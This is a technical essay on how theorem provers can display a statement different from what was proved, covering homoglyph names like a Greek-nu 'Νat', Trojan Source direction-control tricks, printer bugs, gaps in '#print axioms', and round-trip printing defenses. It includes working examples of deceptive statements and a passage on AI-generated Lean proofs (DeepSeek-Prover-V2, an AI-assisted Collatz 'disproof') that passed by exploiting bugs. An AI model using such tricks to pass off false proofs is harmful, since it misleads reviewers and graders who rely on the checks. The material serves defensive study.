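### Can a person review the full term?

The programmer with the bank accounts might look for a theorem that relates the two kinds of subtraction. They agree when the second number is no larger than the first, and Lean displays that fact as

```
∀ (a b : Nat), b ≤ a → ↑(a - b) = ↑a - ↑b
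```

With `pp.all` on, the same statement should look like this:

```
∀ (a b : Nat), @LE.le.{0} Nat instLENat b a →
  @Eq.{1} Int
    (@Nat.cast.{0} Int instNatCastInt
      (@HSub.hSub.{0, 0, 0} Nat Nat Nat (@instHSub.{0} Nat instSubNat) a b))
    (@HSub.hSub.{0, 0, 0} Int Int Int (@instHSub.{0} Int Int.instSubInt)
      (@Nat.cast.{0} Int instNatCastInt a)
      (@Nat.cast.{0} Int instNatCastInt b))
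```

The first version has about 40 characters and the second about 300. The longer one is better for this purpose. It has `Nat Nat Nat` after one subtraction and `Int Int Int` after the other, so nobody could confuse them. A patient reader can get through it in a few minutes and learn which eleven constants the statement uses.

But this theorem is tiny. Each operator adds an instance and several copies of a type, and in abstract algebra both the type and the instance can be long expressions. A statement that fills half a page in the ordinary display could take many pages in the full one. Rocq's manual warns that `Printing All` can produce terms "so big they become very hard to read", and suggests turning off only the notations that are in the way. The length also makes mistakes easier to miss. Most people skimming several pages of this would overlook `instNatAdd`, and a dishonest author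 would choose the name for that reason.

Users have asked for something between the default display and `pp.all`. Marasingha (2021), in *printing inferred quantities and `pp.all`*, wanted to see an argument that Lean 3 had inferred without losing the notation. Lean 4 has an experimental option, `pp.analyze`, which is meant to add just enough annotations for Lean to read the text back correctly. Glöckle (2024), in *pretty print for elaborator input*, reported that terms his group copied from Lean's output often failed when they pasted them back in. Kyle Miller suggested `pp.analyze` but said that it wasn't perfect and had been getting very little attention. He added that `pp.all` should always work, though it produces very large terms. Eric Wieser found an exception. Lean allows a reserved word as a name if it is in special quotation marks, as in `«forall»`, but `pp.all` printed the name without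 the marks, and Lean couldn't parse the result. Miller called this a bug and said there were plans to fix it.

Even a perfect version of `pp.analyze` might not expose Rute's theorem. One of its options, `pp.analyze.checkInstances`, makes Lean confirm that it can find the same instances again, but this check uses the instances in force where it runs. Inside Rute's file, Lean would look for an instance of `+` on the natural numbers, find `instNatAdd` again and presumably add nothing to the display. From a file that imports the theorem, the search would find `instAddNat`, and the mismatch should show up.

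An unfamiliar instance in the `+` position may also be harmless. In a large library, Lean can often reach the same addition by several routes, for instance directly or through the fact that the integers form a ring. The full terms differ but unfold to the same thing. Rute raised this as a practical worry for any tool that compares statements. A human reviewer has the same difficulty, and needs a test like the `rfl` comparison above to find out whether an unfamiliar instance matters.

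It is better to list the constants in the full term and filter them, as for `twin_primes`. For `foo` the list has seven entries, and only `instNatAdd` comes from the submitted file, so there is only one definition to read. This doesn't help the programmer in the bank account example, because every constant in her theorem comes from Lean itself. She needs to know which subtraction she used, and using `pp.explicit` on a single short statement is enough to show her.

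Reading a full term closely is worthwhile when many proofs depend on one statement. Rute proposed that a trusted party write the reference statement independently of any proof, test it extensively and, ideally, inspect its full term by hand. For a prize problem or a benchmark, the trusted party would need to do this only once, even if thousands of submissions followed.

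## Can look-alike or invisible characters disguise a statement?

A Lean file can define a type called `Νat` alongside the standard `Nat`. The standard name begins with the Latin N, and the new one begins with the Greek capital nu, which most fonts draw in the same shape.

```
abbrev Νat := Unit            -- Greek capital nu

theorem all_equal (a b : Νat) : a = b := rfl
```

`Unit` has only one element, so Lean should accept the proof. `#check all_equal` should then print `all_equal (a b : Νat) : a = b`, which looks like a claim that all natural numbers are equal.

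A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers called code points, and a font supplies a shape for each. The Latin N is number 78 and the Greek capital nu is 925, or U+004E and U+039D in Unicode's hexadecimal notation. A person reading the text sees only the shapes, not the numbers that the parser uses.

A look-alike name defeats several of the checks that catch ordinary shadowing. Neither `pp.fullNames` nor `pp.all` helps, because `Νat` is the type's full name. The round trip also succeeds, because text copied from the screen contains the Greek letter and parses to the same term. A reader who types `#print Nat` on her keyboard gets the definition of the standard natural numbers, and may wrongly conclude that the theorem is about them.

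She can expose the trick by typing the whole statement herself and offering the theorem as its proof:

```
example (a b : Nat) : a = b := all_equal a b
```

Lean should reject this, with an error message in which the two types look identical. To see the difference, she can copy the name into a command that prints its code points:

```
#eval "Νat".toList.map Char.toNat      -- [925, 97, 116]
```

The code points of the genuine `Nat` are `[78, 97, 116]`. Listing the constants in the statement and filtering them by the file that defines them also exposes the look-alike, because `Νat` is defined in the submitted file.

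### Homoglyphs, invisible characters and reordered text

The Greek capital nu is a homoglyph of N, a character that looks the same or nearly the same as another. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) mentions that in July 2000 fraudsters registered paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, to collect PayPal passwords. Unicode offers far more characters to choose from, with 143,859 in the version the paper used.

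Some characters, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), have no shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 characters in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories had no visible effect when displayed in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It warns that the result depends on the program, since some browsers and editors show a mark or a gap for characters that others hide.

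Other characters change the order of the text around them. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode has rules for mixing directions on one line, and control characters for cases that the rules handle badly. The character RLI starts a right-to-left passage, LRI starts a left-to-right one, and PDI ends either. Boucher and Anderson give this sequence:

```
stored:     RLI LRI a b c PDI LRI d e f PDI PDI
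displayed:  d e f a b c
```

Each inner passage keeps its own order, but the outer passage arranges the two inner passages from right to left, so the one stored second appears first. An author can nest passages to rearrange a line into almost any order. The end of the line closes any open passage.

### The Trojan Source attack

Boucher and Anderson used these control characters to make a programmer see different source code from what the compiler reads. Most languages reject the characters in code but allow them in comments and quoted strings. A control character inside a comment can make comment text look like code on the screen, or code look like part of the comment.

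In their Python example, a function appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. The balance stays at 100 because the word `return`, which appears to be part of a comment, is live code that ends the function early. Conversely, in a C program, a test for administrator rights appears to be live code but is inside a comment, so the program greets every user as an administrator.

Researchers built working examples of code disguised with control characters in twelve languages, including C, Java, Python, Rust and Go, and tested ten code editors and three code-hosting websites. VS Code displayed the disguised version on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, and so did GitHub in Chrome and Firefox. Vim usually showed the control characters as numbers.

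Look-alike characters worked nearly as well. In a test with two functions called `sayHello`, one spelled with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic Н, the wrong function ran in ten of the twelve languages. Only Rust's compiler warned that the name could be confused with another, although GNU's C and C++ compilers happened to reject the program. Nearly every compiler rejected invisible characters in function names.

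In July 2021 Boucher and Anderson began contacting the nineteen organizations responsible, and gave them 99 days before going public. Nine promised a patch. Rust's compiler now rejects these control characters in source code unless the programmer writes them as escape codes, and GCC warns about their misuse by default. The LLVM project put its check in a separate tool because it worried about slowing the compiler down. The Java team thought editors should handle the problem. Gathman (2021), in *Re: Trojan Source Attacks*, similarly agreed with a remark that the display of Unicode is a matter for the user interface. Boucher and Anderson accepted that the fault isn't strictly the compiler's but wanted compilers to protect people anyway, since a compiler processes every file, including those nobody opens in an editor.

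GitHub now puts a warning banner on files with these characters, and VS Code marks the characters and possible look-alikes by default. The Debian and Firefox projects have also added checks. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewers and automated tests all missed a look-alike letter in a trial change, according to *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). The project then added a job that checks every UTF-8 sequence in its repository.

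The attack seems to have been rare before the announcement. GitHub searched over a billion commits (recorded changes) from 2021 for unclosed control characters in comments and strings, and found 7,444. Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of these to be false positives, such as malformed strings in right-to-left languages. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript and an example in a security tool that scans for the attack.

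### Which letters can appear in a name?

Provers differ widely in which characters they accept. The rules below come from Lean's reference manual, Coq's *Basic notions and conventions* and Agda's *Lexical Structure*. Agda, like Lean and Rocq, is a prover based on type theory.

| | Characters allowed in names | Characters allowed in comments |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | English letters, accented Latin letters, Greek, Coptic, letter-like symbols such as ℕ; almost anything inside « » | any |
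| Rocq | Latin, Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese characters and others, plus the non-breaking space | any |
| Agda | almost any character except whitespace and a few reserved symbols | any |

Lean 3 allowed the Greek capital nu, which looks like a Latin N, in names. In *What is going on?*, a thread that began with a puzzle by Lau (2020), Mario Carneiro posted the code that decided which characters were allowed. It accepted every Greek capital from U+0391 to U+03A9 except Π and Σ, and nu is U+039D. Lean 4 also accepts Greek letters. By my count, fourteen Greek capitals look like Latin ones. They include rho, so an author can define a `Nat.Ρrime`, spelled with a rho, whose full name looks exactly like Mathlib's `Nat.Prime`.

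Lean doesn't accept Cyrillic letters in ordinary names. It accepts them between the quotation marks « and », but then the marks should appear in the output. A quoted name can also contain text-direction control characters, which could reorder the line that `#check` prints.

In Rocq, `nat` with a Cyrillic а is an ordinary name. The non-breaking space makes something stranger possible. It looks like a space, but Rocq treats it as a letter, so one name can look like a function applied to an argument. The symbol ␣ marks the non-breaking space here:

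```
Definition prime␣4 : Prop := True.

Theorem four_is_prime : prime␣4.
Proof. exact I. Qed.
```

`Check four_is_prime` should print what looks like `prime 4`, a function applied to the number 4. In this file, it is the seven-character name of a single constant, and the apparent space is a no-break space (U+00A0). The reader can detect this by running `Check prime`, which should fail because the file has no function `prime`, or by searching the file for U+00A0.

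An Agda author doesn't need any unusual characters. The manual gives `1+2` and `x=y` as valid names and warns that spaces matter more than in other languages. So this should be a correct Agda file:

```
data 2+2≡5 : Set where
  yes : 2+2≡5

surprise : 2+2≡5
surprise = yes
```

The first two lines define a statement named `2+2≡5` and give it a proof, `yes`. A real equation would need spaces, as in `2 + 2 ≡ 5`. Experienced Agda users know to look for the spaces, but a mathematician reading a screenshot may not.

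Isabelle instead stores mathematical symbols in its files under plain names, such as `\<forall>` for ∀, and its editor displays the symbols. The Greek letters allowed in identifiers come from a fixed list that omits capital nu. The list does include capital upsilon, which resembles a Y, but an ordinary text editor shows it as `\<Upsilon>`.

### A theorem with half its statement in a comment

All three manuals in the table allow any text in comments, so Trojan Source should carry over to statements of theorems. Here is a Lean version, worked out from the rules above, with the control characters in braces:

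```
theorem small (n : Nat) :
    /- {RLI}{LRI} n < 5 ∧{PDI}{LRI}main result -/
    n = n := rfl
```

Lean skips everything from `/-` to `-/` and proves that n equals itself. A program that obeys the control characters will swap the two blocks in the middle line and display

```
theorem small (n : Nat) :
    /- main result -/ n < 5 ∧
    n = n := rfl
```

The theorem now seems to include the claim that every natural number is less than 5. `#check small` shows the actual statement, because the term has no comments. An editor with syntax coloring may also expose the trick by coloring `n < 5 ∧` as a comment, though Boucher and Anderson expected that most developers wouldn't notice or investigate odd colors.

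### Invisible operators

Notation declarations can use characters that names can't. Baliuka (2024), in *Whitelist for Unicode?*, found that Lean 4 rejected a Japanese letter in the middle of a name but accepted the same letter as an infix symbol for addition.

The symbol can also be invisible. In the thread that Lau started, Shing Tak Lam declared a Lean 3 notation in which a zero-width character between two numbers in parentheses meant addition. He evaluated `(1234)` three times and got 235, 46 and 127, because the invisible plus sign came after the 1, then the 2, then the 3. With this notation an author could prove `(12) = 3`, which means 1 + 2 = 3. Lam asked people never to do this in real code. Johan Commelin pointed out that Unicode has a character called INVISIBLE TIMES, and Lam found an INVISIBLE PLUS.

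Turning off `pp.notation` exposes the hidden plus sign in Lean.

Baliuka also tried some unusual visible characters in Lean 4. An arrow that sits on top of the preceding letter worked as a plus sign. So did the Iranian rial sign, a right-to-left character that can change the order in which the operands appear on screen. The Lean extension for VS Code had a keyboard shortcut for the rial sign at the time, and Baliuka asked its developers to remove the shortcut.

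### Honest mistakes

Most trouble with similar characters is accidental. In Lean, "3 divides 6" is written `3 ∣ 6`, with the character U+2223. The vertical bar on a keyboard, U+007C, looks almost the same but has other uses, such as separating the cases of a definition. Someone who types the wrong one normally gets a syntax error, which is annoying but harmless.

Lau's puzzle was harmless in this way. The proof introduced an object under a Greek name and then referred to it with the Latin letter N, so it looked fine, but Lean couldn't match the two. Kevin Buzzard noticed that the chat server had put red boxes around some of the letters. Lam then posted a version with the Greek letter omicron in place of o, and the boxes disappeared.

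The symbol ℕ is more dangerous. Mathlib defines it as notation for the natural numbers, but Lean also allows ℕ in names. In a file that doesn't import Mathlib, Lean by default turns ℕ into an implicit argument, as it did with `Asnwer`, so a theorem that begins `(n : ℕ)` is about an arbitrary type. `#check` should show `{ℕ : Sort u_1}` among the arguments.

In July 2024, Baliuka counted 610 different characters in Mathlib's source files. They included zero-width characters in the documentation, which nobody in the discussion could explain. He later found thin non-breaking spaces that Patrick Massot had added by accident, since French typography puts one before a colon and his keyboard layout makes them easy to type. These characters were accidents, and Lau, Lam and Baliuka created their tricks as demonstrations, not to pass off a false theorem.

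### Defenses

Unicode publishes data on which characters people are likely to confuse, along with a method for comparing names. The method replaces each character with a standard look-alike to produce the name's skeleton. Since Greek capital nu becomes N, `Νat` and `Nat` have the same skeleton. According to the compiler source file *non ascii idents.rs*, Rust computes the skeleton of every name in a program and reports any two different names whose skeletons match.

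*ShamFinder* (2019) built a new database based on how characters look and found many homoglyphs missing from Unicode's list. For provers, false alarms would be a bigger nuisance than these gaps. Unicode counts the Greek α as confusable with a, and Lean users constantly write α for a type and a for one of its elements, so copying Rust's check directly would flag a large part of Mathlib. A more useful rule might flag only words that mix alphabets, like `Νat`, and ignore single letters.

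Mathlib instead has a list of permitted characters in its linter, a program that checks files for style and common errors. According to Mathlib's documentation, the list consists of certain ASCII characters, the characters with a keyboard shortcut in the VS Code extension, and some others that Mathlib already used. Mathlib's *Text-based linters* also describes a check for misplaced variant selectors, which are invisible characters that choose between the plain and emoji forms of a symbol.

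Not everyone in the 2024 discussion saw the need. Bolton Bailey argued that tricky characters couldn't make Mathlib inconsistent, because the kernel checks every theorem. He thought it was more reasonable to worry about definitions, which might not be what they appear to be, but he didn't consider such an attack a big concern for people doing research mathematics. Commelin wanted stronger reasons before adding to contributors' work, and asked whether checking notation commands would be enough. That position is fair for a library whose maintainers read every contribution, but much weaker for a file from a stranger, which could contain a deceptive definition like `Νat`.

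The list of permitted characters would exclude a zero-width space or a direction control, but not a permitted Greek letter inside a Latin word, because each character is checked separately. The list applies only to Mathlib, so it doesn't protect someone who downloads a proof from elsewhere.

VS Code's highlighting works in any file the user opens, but it is less useful the more legitimate characters it marks. Greek letters are more common in Lean proofs than in C programs. Users who tire of the warnings can switch them off, and then nothing marks the Greek letter at the start of `Νat`.

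## Which printing errors have been reported, and what did developers say?

Provers sometimes print the wrong text even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Users of Lean and Rocq have been reporting such errors for years, and most have a small technical cause. If someone enters the printed text back into the prover and the parser rejects it, the reader loses some time, but if the text parses as a different statement, she may believe something that nobody proved.

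### Missing parentheses

Gadgil (2023), in *Bug in delaborator?*, described a program for extracting data from Lean that was losing brackets. His test function had the body `f (g a) b`, which applies f to two things, `g a` and `b`. Lean's `#print` command displayed it correctly, but his program printed

```
fun {α β γ α'} f g a b => f g a b
```

where f seems to take three arguments. Gadgil had called the delaborator and the formatter but skipped the parenthesizer, which belongs between them. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, listed the three stages and let him guess which was missing. Calling `ppTerm`, which includes the parenthesizer, fixed the output. Lean would reject the faulty text, because g is a function and f expects something else as its first argument. Lean's own display was right all along, but a tool built from parts of the printer can drop brackets without any warning.

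In December 2025 a report came in where the meaning did change. Skrivan (2025), in *disappearing brackets when pretty printing syntax*, had defined a small language inside Lean with the usual `+` and `*`. He built the sum a + b, multiplied it by d, and put the result after the word `return`. Lean printed the expression before and after the last step:

```
before: (a + b) * d
after: return a + b * d
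```

The product inside `return` was the same tree in both lines, but with a = 1, b = 2 and d = 3, the first line gives 9 and the second gives 7. No theorem was involved, since Skrivan had assembled these pieces of syntax by hand. But people who verify programs in Lean often define a programming language this way, and if a bracket is lost, their readers could see a different program from the one they verified.

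Some missing brackets are harmless. In *Coq eats expression parentheses*, a thread on Rocq's forum, a user was puzzled that Rocq printed `(a+b)+c` as `a+b+c`. The reply explained that brackets affect how the parser builds the syntax tree but are not part of it, and that the printer inserts them only where the tree requires them. Addition groups from the left, so both expressions give the same tree.

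Broshi (2026), in *Pretty printer parentheses*, asked how Lean decides when to print parentheses, after it printed `(n)! + (p.fst)!` as `n ! + p.1!`. Aaron Liu answered that the parenthesizer adds parentheses back. The space in `n !` is necessary because Lean allows exclamation marks in names, so `n!` would be a single name. Liu had once written a custom parenthesizer for factorials, which worked but "felt really hacky".

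### Lost types and captured variables

Lean used to reject some terms with the error that `m` was a `HashMap Nat Nat` but the function needed a `HashMap Nat Nat`. A `HashMap` is a lookup table, here from numbers to numbers. Its type also has two hidden arguments, which specify how to compare keys and how to hash them (turn them into table positions). The two types had different hashing methods, which the printer left out. The documentation of *Lean.Meta.Check* describes the fix, a function that compares the two terms and turns on `pp.explicit` where needed to expose a hidden difference. The fix needs two terms to compare, so it doesn't help a user who runs `#check` on a single theorem.

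Hidden types can also make one variable look like another. HOL Light allows a number called x and a truth value called x in the same formula, since the two differ in type. In the versions Adams examined, this script should produce a misleading theorem:

```
let x = mk_var ("x",`:num`) and b = mk_var ("x",`:bool`) in
EXISTS (mk_exists (x, mk_forall (b, mk_eq (x,`0`))), `0`)
       (GEN b (REFL `0`));;
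```

The first line creates the two variables. The rest proves that there is a number x such that, for every truth value x, the number x equals 0. That is true, because 0 is such a number and the truth value plays no part. HOL Light should display it as

```
|- ?x. !x. x = 0
```

Readers and the parser will both connect the last x to the nearest quantifier, `!`, so that the formula means every number is 0. Printing the types reveals the misreading. Lean and Rocq avoid this problem because their terms record by position which quantifier a variable belongs to and keep the name only as a label. Their printers still have to choose a fresh name whenever two labels would clash.

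### Notation that prints but does not parse

Mathlib has a notation for the integral of a function between two endpoints. Sorg (2025), in *Interval integral pretty print*, entered the first line below, and Lean printed the second:

```
∫ (x : ℝ) in (0)..1, x
∫ (x : ℝ) in 0 ..1, x
```

The second line is a syntax error. Kyle Miller traced it to the way Lean divides text into tokens. Without brackets around the 0, Lean could read the 0 and the first dot as the start of a decimal, `0.`, so the printer puts a space between them. But the second dot then runs into the 1, and `.1` looks like a decimal too. Sorg found that Lean accepted a space before the 1 if he kept the brackets around the 0, but the printed text stayed the same.

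Miller suggested changing the notation's symbol from `..` to one with spaces on both sides, and thought there might also be a bug in Lean itself. He explained that the parenthesizer couldn't help because it adds brackets where the grammar needs them and doesn't consider how characters combine into tokens. Mario Carneiro agreed that extra spaces were usually the best remedy. The discussion ended without a fix.

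In Rocq, notations can interfere with each other. JasonGross (2018) reported an example in *only parsing notations should not disable the printing of other notations*. The function `Literal` had a hidden argument that Rocq couldn't infer from the number 1 alone, so he declared `[ x ]` twice, once for parsing only, with code to calculate the hidden argument, and once as an ordinary notation for `Literal x`. Rocq should then have printed `[1]`, but it printed `Literal 1`. If a user typed that back in, Rocq would reject it because it couldn't infer the hidden argument.

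Gross guessed, and a developer confirmed, that Rocq was treating the two declarations as the same because it considered a blank equal to any piece of proof-writing code. A 2020 fix, included in Rocq 8.13, allows one parsing rule for each notation in a scope, plus any number of printing-only rules, and improves the warnings about notations that override each other. But a later parsing-only declaration now cancels an earlier ordinary one, including its printing, so two of Gross's examples still display `Literal 1`.

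Another Rocq report from 2018 came from the developers of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. In *Printing Notation regressed compared to 8.7*, a line that used to appear as `(|==> P) ⊢ P` had become

```
(sbi_bi PROP).(bi_entails) (|==> P)%I P
```

Rocq can store the operation that takes a field out of a record as an ordinary function or in a more compact form, which Iris used for speed. The code that matched terms with notations didn't recognize the compact form, so it never found the `⊢` notation. A developer changed how Rocq interprets notations, and the maintainers kept the report open until the change reached version 8.9 and Iris's tests passed.

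These errors are annoying, but the printed text either fails to parse or shows more detail than necessary. Skrivan's is the only case reported here in which the printed text is a different valid expression, and it wasn't a theorem.

In *Term can be constructed interactively, but not given explicitly*, peterlefanulumsdaine (2013) describes building a term step by step in a version of Coq modified for homotopy type theory, a newer foundation for mathematics. Coq rejected the term when he wrote it out, even with every argument included. Another user replied that the same thing had happened to him and that he had decided to live with it.

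### A proof of False without an error message

The most alarming Lean report of 2025 concerned a message that never appeared. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, posted an example that Kim Morrison of the Lean team shortened to three lines:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

In Lean 4.9.0 this produced no error and no warning, although it appears to prove a falsehood. Zhu worked out the reason:

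1. `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that fits. When it doesn't finish the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof.
2. It marked this `sorry` as one that Lean had already reported as an error, but it hadn't reported anything.
3. `Type _` introduced a universe level that the theorem didn't declare, which is an error. Since the text of that error contained the marked `sorry`, Lean assumed that the user had already heard about the problem and dropped the message.
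4. The error still stopped Lean before it recorded the theorem, which is also before it would have warned about `sorry`.

The file compiled even with warnings set to count as failures. lean4checker also reported success, since there was no recorded proof to recheck. The simplest test is to use the theorem, as in `example : False := f`, which fails because Lean has no theorem called `f`.

A change in Lean 4.13.0 had already made this example produce its messages. Zhu then found a variant, a recursive definition with `apply?` inside its type, that still compiled without messages in the current version. He opened an issue on May 3, and Morrison announced a fix two days later.

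Zhu had found the original example among incorrect proofs by an AI model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Rute wrote that people had believed only custom code placed before a theorem could make Lean skip or alter it, but that this bug showed ordinary tactics inside a proof could do it too. He asked what would happen if the next bug changed the theorem's statement without warning.

### What `#print axioms` left out

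In 2025 users and developers found several cases in which the list from `#print axioms` was too short. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, posted an example that works like this one:

```
def three := 3
def impostor := 4

axiom bogus : False

@[csimp] theorem same : three = impostor := bogus.elim

theorem impossible : three = 4 := by native_decide
```

The axiom `bogus` is false, and `same` uses it to prove that 3 equals 4. The label `@[csimp]` makes Lean's compiler replace `three` with `impostor` when compiling code. `native_decide` then compiles a test of whether `three` equals 4, runs it and accepts the positive result. For Wieser's version of the last theorem, `#print axioms` listed only one axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which is the assumption that compiled code can be trusted.

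The list was right in a narrow sense, because `#print axioms` checks the proof term, which does not refer to the `@[csimp]` theorem that the compiler used. Morrison suggested banning nonstandard axioms from theorems with this label. Wieser preferred a warning, and Morrison agreed. Morrison wanted to exempt `sorry` because she assumed it would never reach a project's main branch, but Wieser objected that an author could then hide a `sorry` behind the label and believe that the theorem was complete.

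In May 2025, in a discussion Wieser started, *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (2025), Zhu pointed out that the function behind `#print axioms` returned an empty list for a theorem that depended on `sorry`. At least one independent checking tool relied on the same function. In September, the release notes for *Lean 4.23.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2025) listed a fix for another omission. The function hadn't followed references from one axiom to another, so the list for a theorem proved by `native_decide` could lack `Lean.trustCompiler`.

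In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a more thorough change, which took effect in Lean 4.29.0 according to the Lean Language Reference. The tactic now runs the computation itself and adds a separate axiom stating the result. For `impossible`, the list should now include an axiom stating that the test `three = 4` came out true, which a reader can see is wrong. The list presumably still omits `bogus`.

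The axiom list can also be too long, because it includes every axiom the proof uses, even those the theorem doesn't need. In July 2025, a short definition about odd numbers depended on the axiom of choice only because its proof used a library fact about addition. A slightly different proof avoided the axiom. Lean's core developers haven't regarded this as a problem.

Isabelle had a similar gap. In July 2017 Kubota attached a file to a message on the Isabelle mailing list that used `check_sorry`, a command posted there to detect theorems that depend on `sorry`. Its main steps, with the names changed, are

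```
lemma unproved: "(1::nat) + 1 = 3" sorry

class odd_sum = semiring_1 + assumes odd_sum: "1 + 1 = 3"
instance nat :: odd_sum by intro_classes (rule unproved)
lemmas laundered = odd_sum [where ?'a = nat]
```

The class `odd_sum` covers number systems in which 1 + 1 = 3. The `instance` line uses the unproved lemma to put the natural numbers in that class, and the last line then derives the same equation from their membership. `check_sorry` could detect the missing proof behind the first lemma but not behind the last. Kubota then proved `False` in the same way.

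### Must the printer be trusted?

Kubota's example was part of a dispute about which parts of a prover have to withstand a hostile user. He distinguished three levels: the kernel, the printer and parser, and the match between a mathematical model and reality, such as between a microprocessor's description and the actual chip. He denied that the participants had been talking about different things. They had kept to mathematics, he wrote, until one of them cited a 1989 paper by Cohn that is mainly about the third level. HOL Zero, which others had chosen as an example, concentrates on the second.

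Ken K. and another participant agreed that the kernel must be sound whether or not the user is malicious. He held records of what a theorem depends on to the same standard, though someone on the list had called that expectation a "fanciful interpretation of the documentation". He asked less of the printer because he doubted that a highly interactive prover could protect it. He had designed his own prover, R0, for expressiveness rather than automation. In a post to the HOL list (Ken K., 2017), he wrote that R0 has no language for programming tactics and that formalizing larger proofs in it would be "quite exhausting".

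Makarius Wenzel, a leading Isabelle developer, doubted that there was a clear boundary even around the kernel. In December 2016, in the thread *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy*, he answered a report that two proofs running in parallel could each rely on the other. He wrote that Isabelle didn't have "the kernel" that people imagined. He also asked whether the problem had come up in real work or in an artificial example, which he said made an important difference because no prover was completely correct. He later explained that when he built the parallel system, he knew that circular proofs hardly ever occur in practice but could be used to attack it, and that the protection he had added was unfinished. He called users' belief that Isabelle was unbreakable "mainly a social problem".

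His remarks were about soundness, but the same reasoning ranks printing errors low, because they are rare in honest work and don't allow anyone to prove other false theorems. In a 2016 Isabelle thread that included Popescu, one contributor criticized excusing a fault because only a malicious user would find it. By that reasoning, he wrote, mathematicians could have dismissed Bertrand Russell as malicious for defining a set that made early set theory contradictory.

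The comparison works well for a kernel, because one contradiction makes every theorem in the system worthless. It is weaker for a printer, because a misleading display affects only its readers. But those readers may be deciding whether to pay a bounty or install software, and then a sound kernel is little help to them. Kubota also noted that Wiedijk and Adams had deliberately acted as malicious users to test the provers they examined. Most of the known faults would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

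Some Isabelle users regarded preventing this problem as another system's specialty. In the thread with Schmalz, Lars Noschinski mentioned HOL Zero as a prover that tries to stop people from reconfiguring the parser and printer in confusing ways.

### How Lean and Rocq rank these errors today

Both projects treat kernel bugs separately from other bugs. Rocq keeps a public file of critical bugs, which *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites as a record of unsoundness in Rocq's kernel. Gross's report about `[1]` went on the notation system's list instead and took more than two years to close.

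In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it on July 28. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour later.

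Morrison called the `apply?` case "a bad user interface bug", but not a soundness bug, since nobody could use the apparent proof of `False` for anything else. She thought anyone running an AI system or an automatic grader should check that the theorem they are claiming exists. That is reasonable for a tool builder who knows about the problem, but in this case all the usual signs had indicated success.

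The status of `#print axioms` is less clear. Rute wrote in May 2025 that some people counted it as part of what Lean users must trust, while others saw it as a convenience. He proposed an official checker that would compare a theorem with a reference statement and trace its axioms. He wanted any failure of that checker to be treated like a kernel bug, even if the fault was elsewhere.

Lean's documentation now recommends a tool of this kind for high-risk cases, but the guarantee still doesn't cover the printer. The Lean Language Reference says that some external checkers can print a statement without using the source file's notation. *Future work and open issues*, a chapter of the online guide to writing Lean checkers, says those printers stay basic because adding features would be "an unappealing expansion of the trusted code base". It adds that replacing the printer with a trusted parser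 is difficult because any Lean file can change the syntax.

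## How can a parser and printer be built to show what was proved?

Bugs in a prover's printer do much less harm if the prover checks the printer's output before displaying it. Wiedijk's 2012 paper proposes a way to do this with only a small change to the printing code. The printer first passes its text to the parser. If the parser returns the original term, the prover displays the text. If the parser returns another term or an error, the printer tries again with more detail.

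### Parsing the text before showing it

HOL Light's theorem about `U`, the type with one element, would go through two attempts:

| Text the printer tries | What the parser returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `!x y. x = y` | `!(x:A) (y:A). x = y` | a different term, so try again |
| `!(x:U) (y:U). x = y` | `!(x:U) (y:U). x = y` | the same term, so display it |

Formulas that pass the test on the first attempt are displayed as before, so the display gets longer only where the short form loses information. The printer would also restore the type in `!(x:num). x = x`, even though the theorem is still true without it, because the test compares terms and doesn't check whether the text could be refuted.

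The guarantee is easy to prove. The printer shows a text s for a term t only if parse(s) = t, so every formula on the screen satisfies the round-trip condition, however the printer arrived at s. A printer that showed `(a + b) * d` as `a + b * d` would fail this check, and so would the toy Lean rule that displays `foo 13` as `1`.

This works only if every term has at least one text that the parser turns back into it. HOL Light doesn't meet that requirement. Recall the theorem with two variables called x, a number and a truth value. With every type written out, it is

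```
?(x:num). !(x:bool). (x:num) = 0
```

HOL Light's parser binds the last `x` to the nearest quantifier, gives it the type `bool`, and then reports an error because the text annotates it as `num`. Extra type information cannot fix this, so the best the printer can do is show the term's raw data structure with a warning.

The test also depends on the notation in force when the prover runs it. The Rocq theorem `largest` would still appear with `n < m` in its author's file, where `n < m` means m ≤ n, because that text parses back to the right term. The test misses Adams's exchange of truth and falsehood for the same reason.

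A stricter variant would parse the text in a clean session that contains only a trusted library and the submitted definitions, without the submitted notation. There, `n < m` would parse as the ordinary "less than", so the printer would detect the difference and print `m <= n` instead. Honest authors would also lose their notation unless the reader had approved it beforehand.

### HOL Zero

In HOL Zero, a small prover from the same family as HOL Light, Adams designed the parser and printer together so that both could handle awkward terms.

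Irregular names are the easiest problem to solve. HOL Zero puts quotation marks around them, so the trivial theorem about a variable called `!y. y`, which HOL Light displayed as `?x. !y. y = x`, becomes

```
?x. "!y. y" = x
```

and nobody will take the part in quotation marks for a quantifier. The parser treats everything between the marks as one name. A variable that shares its name with a constant needs a mark as well, since otherwise a variable called `T` would look like truth.

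A parser must infer types differently to handle variables that share a name but not a type. Provers in this family use the Hindley–Milner method, which gives each unknown type a placeholder, collects the constraints that the formula imposes, and solves them. In `x + 1 = y`, the plus sign forces x to be a number, and the equals sign then forces y to be a number too. The usual parsers use a single placeholder for all occurrences of a name within the same scope, so HOL Light can't read the formula with two x's of different types.

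Adams adapted the method to allow such formulas. A simple version of the idea has two stages:

1. Give every occurrence of a variable its own placeholder, and solve the constraints from the annotations and the functions.
2. Connect each occurrence to the nearest enclosing quantifier that has the same name and a compatible type.

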